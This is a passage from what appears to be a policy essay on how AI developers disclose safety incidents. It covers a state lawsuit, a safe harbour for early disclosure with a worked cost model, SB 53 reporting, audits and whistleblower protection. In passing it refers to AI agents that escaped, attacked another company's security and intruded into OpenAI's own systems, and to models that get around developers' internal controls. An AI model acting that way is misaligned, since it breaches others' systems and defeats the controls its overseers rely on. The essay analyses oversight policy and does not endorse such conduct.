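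If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI was more guarded with a state that could punish it than with an evaluator it had invited. The threat of liability plausibly explains this, because any detailed answer might become evidence of another violation. Bonta has already used OpenAI's admission that Hugging Face alerted it to the attack as evidence of poor monitoring, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed. But OpenAI may also have redacted messages to protect the victims or to hide unfixed security flaws. It had limited METR's access before any state sued over the breach, and Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment without facing a lawsuit over it. Developers would therefore be guarded even without liability, though liability probably makes them more so.

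A court can order a company to produce documents, which no evaluator can do. If the case reaches that stage, the documents may show which of the 80 incidents were serious and what managers knew about them. If the parties settle first, the public may never learn either.

### Protecting developers that disclose early

A safe harbour for early disclosure would reduce or remove the penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own error or incident. The argument for one is that the developer is often the only party that knows what happened. Other companies can protect themselves if it reports a new kind of escape at once, but its lawyers will advise against reporting if the report could bring a fine.

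Aviation has an arrangement of this kind. NASA collects reports from pilots and others about unsafe events and removes details that could identify them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The objection is that a developer could lie, collect the profit and then confess without penalty. The running example shows when this is a problem. A lie earns 1 and has a 10% chance of coming out if the developer stays silent. Exposure costs the developer future business worth 3 and a fine of 10, so silence costs 1.3 on average. If customers partly forgive a developer that confesses, it loses future business worth only 0.5.

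| Fine after a confession | Total cost of confessing | Does the developer confess once it has lied? | Is lying still unprofitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | No, silence costs 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | Yes | No, it keeps 0.5 |

A complete safe harbour weakens deterrence, but a reduced fine of between 0.5 and 0.8 gets developers to disclose the facts without making lies profitable. The reduced fine would also encourage developers that made honest mistakes to confess, and they probably account for more of the early reports.

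The reduced fine doesn't encourage confession when lies are rarely discovered. If the chance of discovery is 1%, a developer's expected loss from staying silent is only 0.13. If it confesses, it loses 0.5 in trust, so it keeps quiet even if the law waives the fine entirely. A safe harbour therefore works only if there is a good chance that someone will discover the lie anyway or if the developer can confess in private. Private reports help regulators but don't inform customers.

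### Reports, audits and insiders

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents privately to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). The office publishes only anonymised annual totals, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. A developer therefore loses little reputation by reporting, but customers cannot tell from the totals which developers to avoid.

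Public disclosure is still voluntary in most cases. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI announced its breach, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. A company that discloses first takes all the bad publicity, so it has a reason to want its rivals to be required to disclose too.

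In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the July attack but not the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger rules to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

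Audits would raise the chance of discovery more directly. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of the bill required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 and have the auditor send a summary to the Attorney General, but the final law left this out. If one false claim about conduct in ten is discovered today, and audits would catch half of the rest, 55% would be discovered with audits. At a δ of 0.9, a developer that lied would then expect to lose 1.65 in future business for a gain of 1, so it would tell the truth even without a fine, provided the findings were public. If the summary were confidential, customers would not learn of the findings, and deterrence would depend on a $1 million penalty.

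An auditor also has to decide what to examine, while employees may already know where the problems are. Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop staff who deal with these risks from disclosing a serious danger or a breach of the law, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not protect a researcher who takes the same facts to a newspaper.

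Small changes in employees' willingness to speak can matter. If ten people know that a claim is false and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 40%. That exceeds the one in three needed to deter the lie when δ is 0.9, but only if the report leads to a public finding.

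SB 53 protects employees who blow the whistle but does not pay them, whereas Shapira and Zingales favor paying insiders who expose polluters. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who knows that a safety claim is false could therefore earn a large reward if the claim also misled investors, but nothing if it misled only the public.
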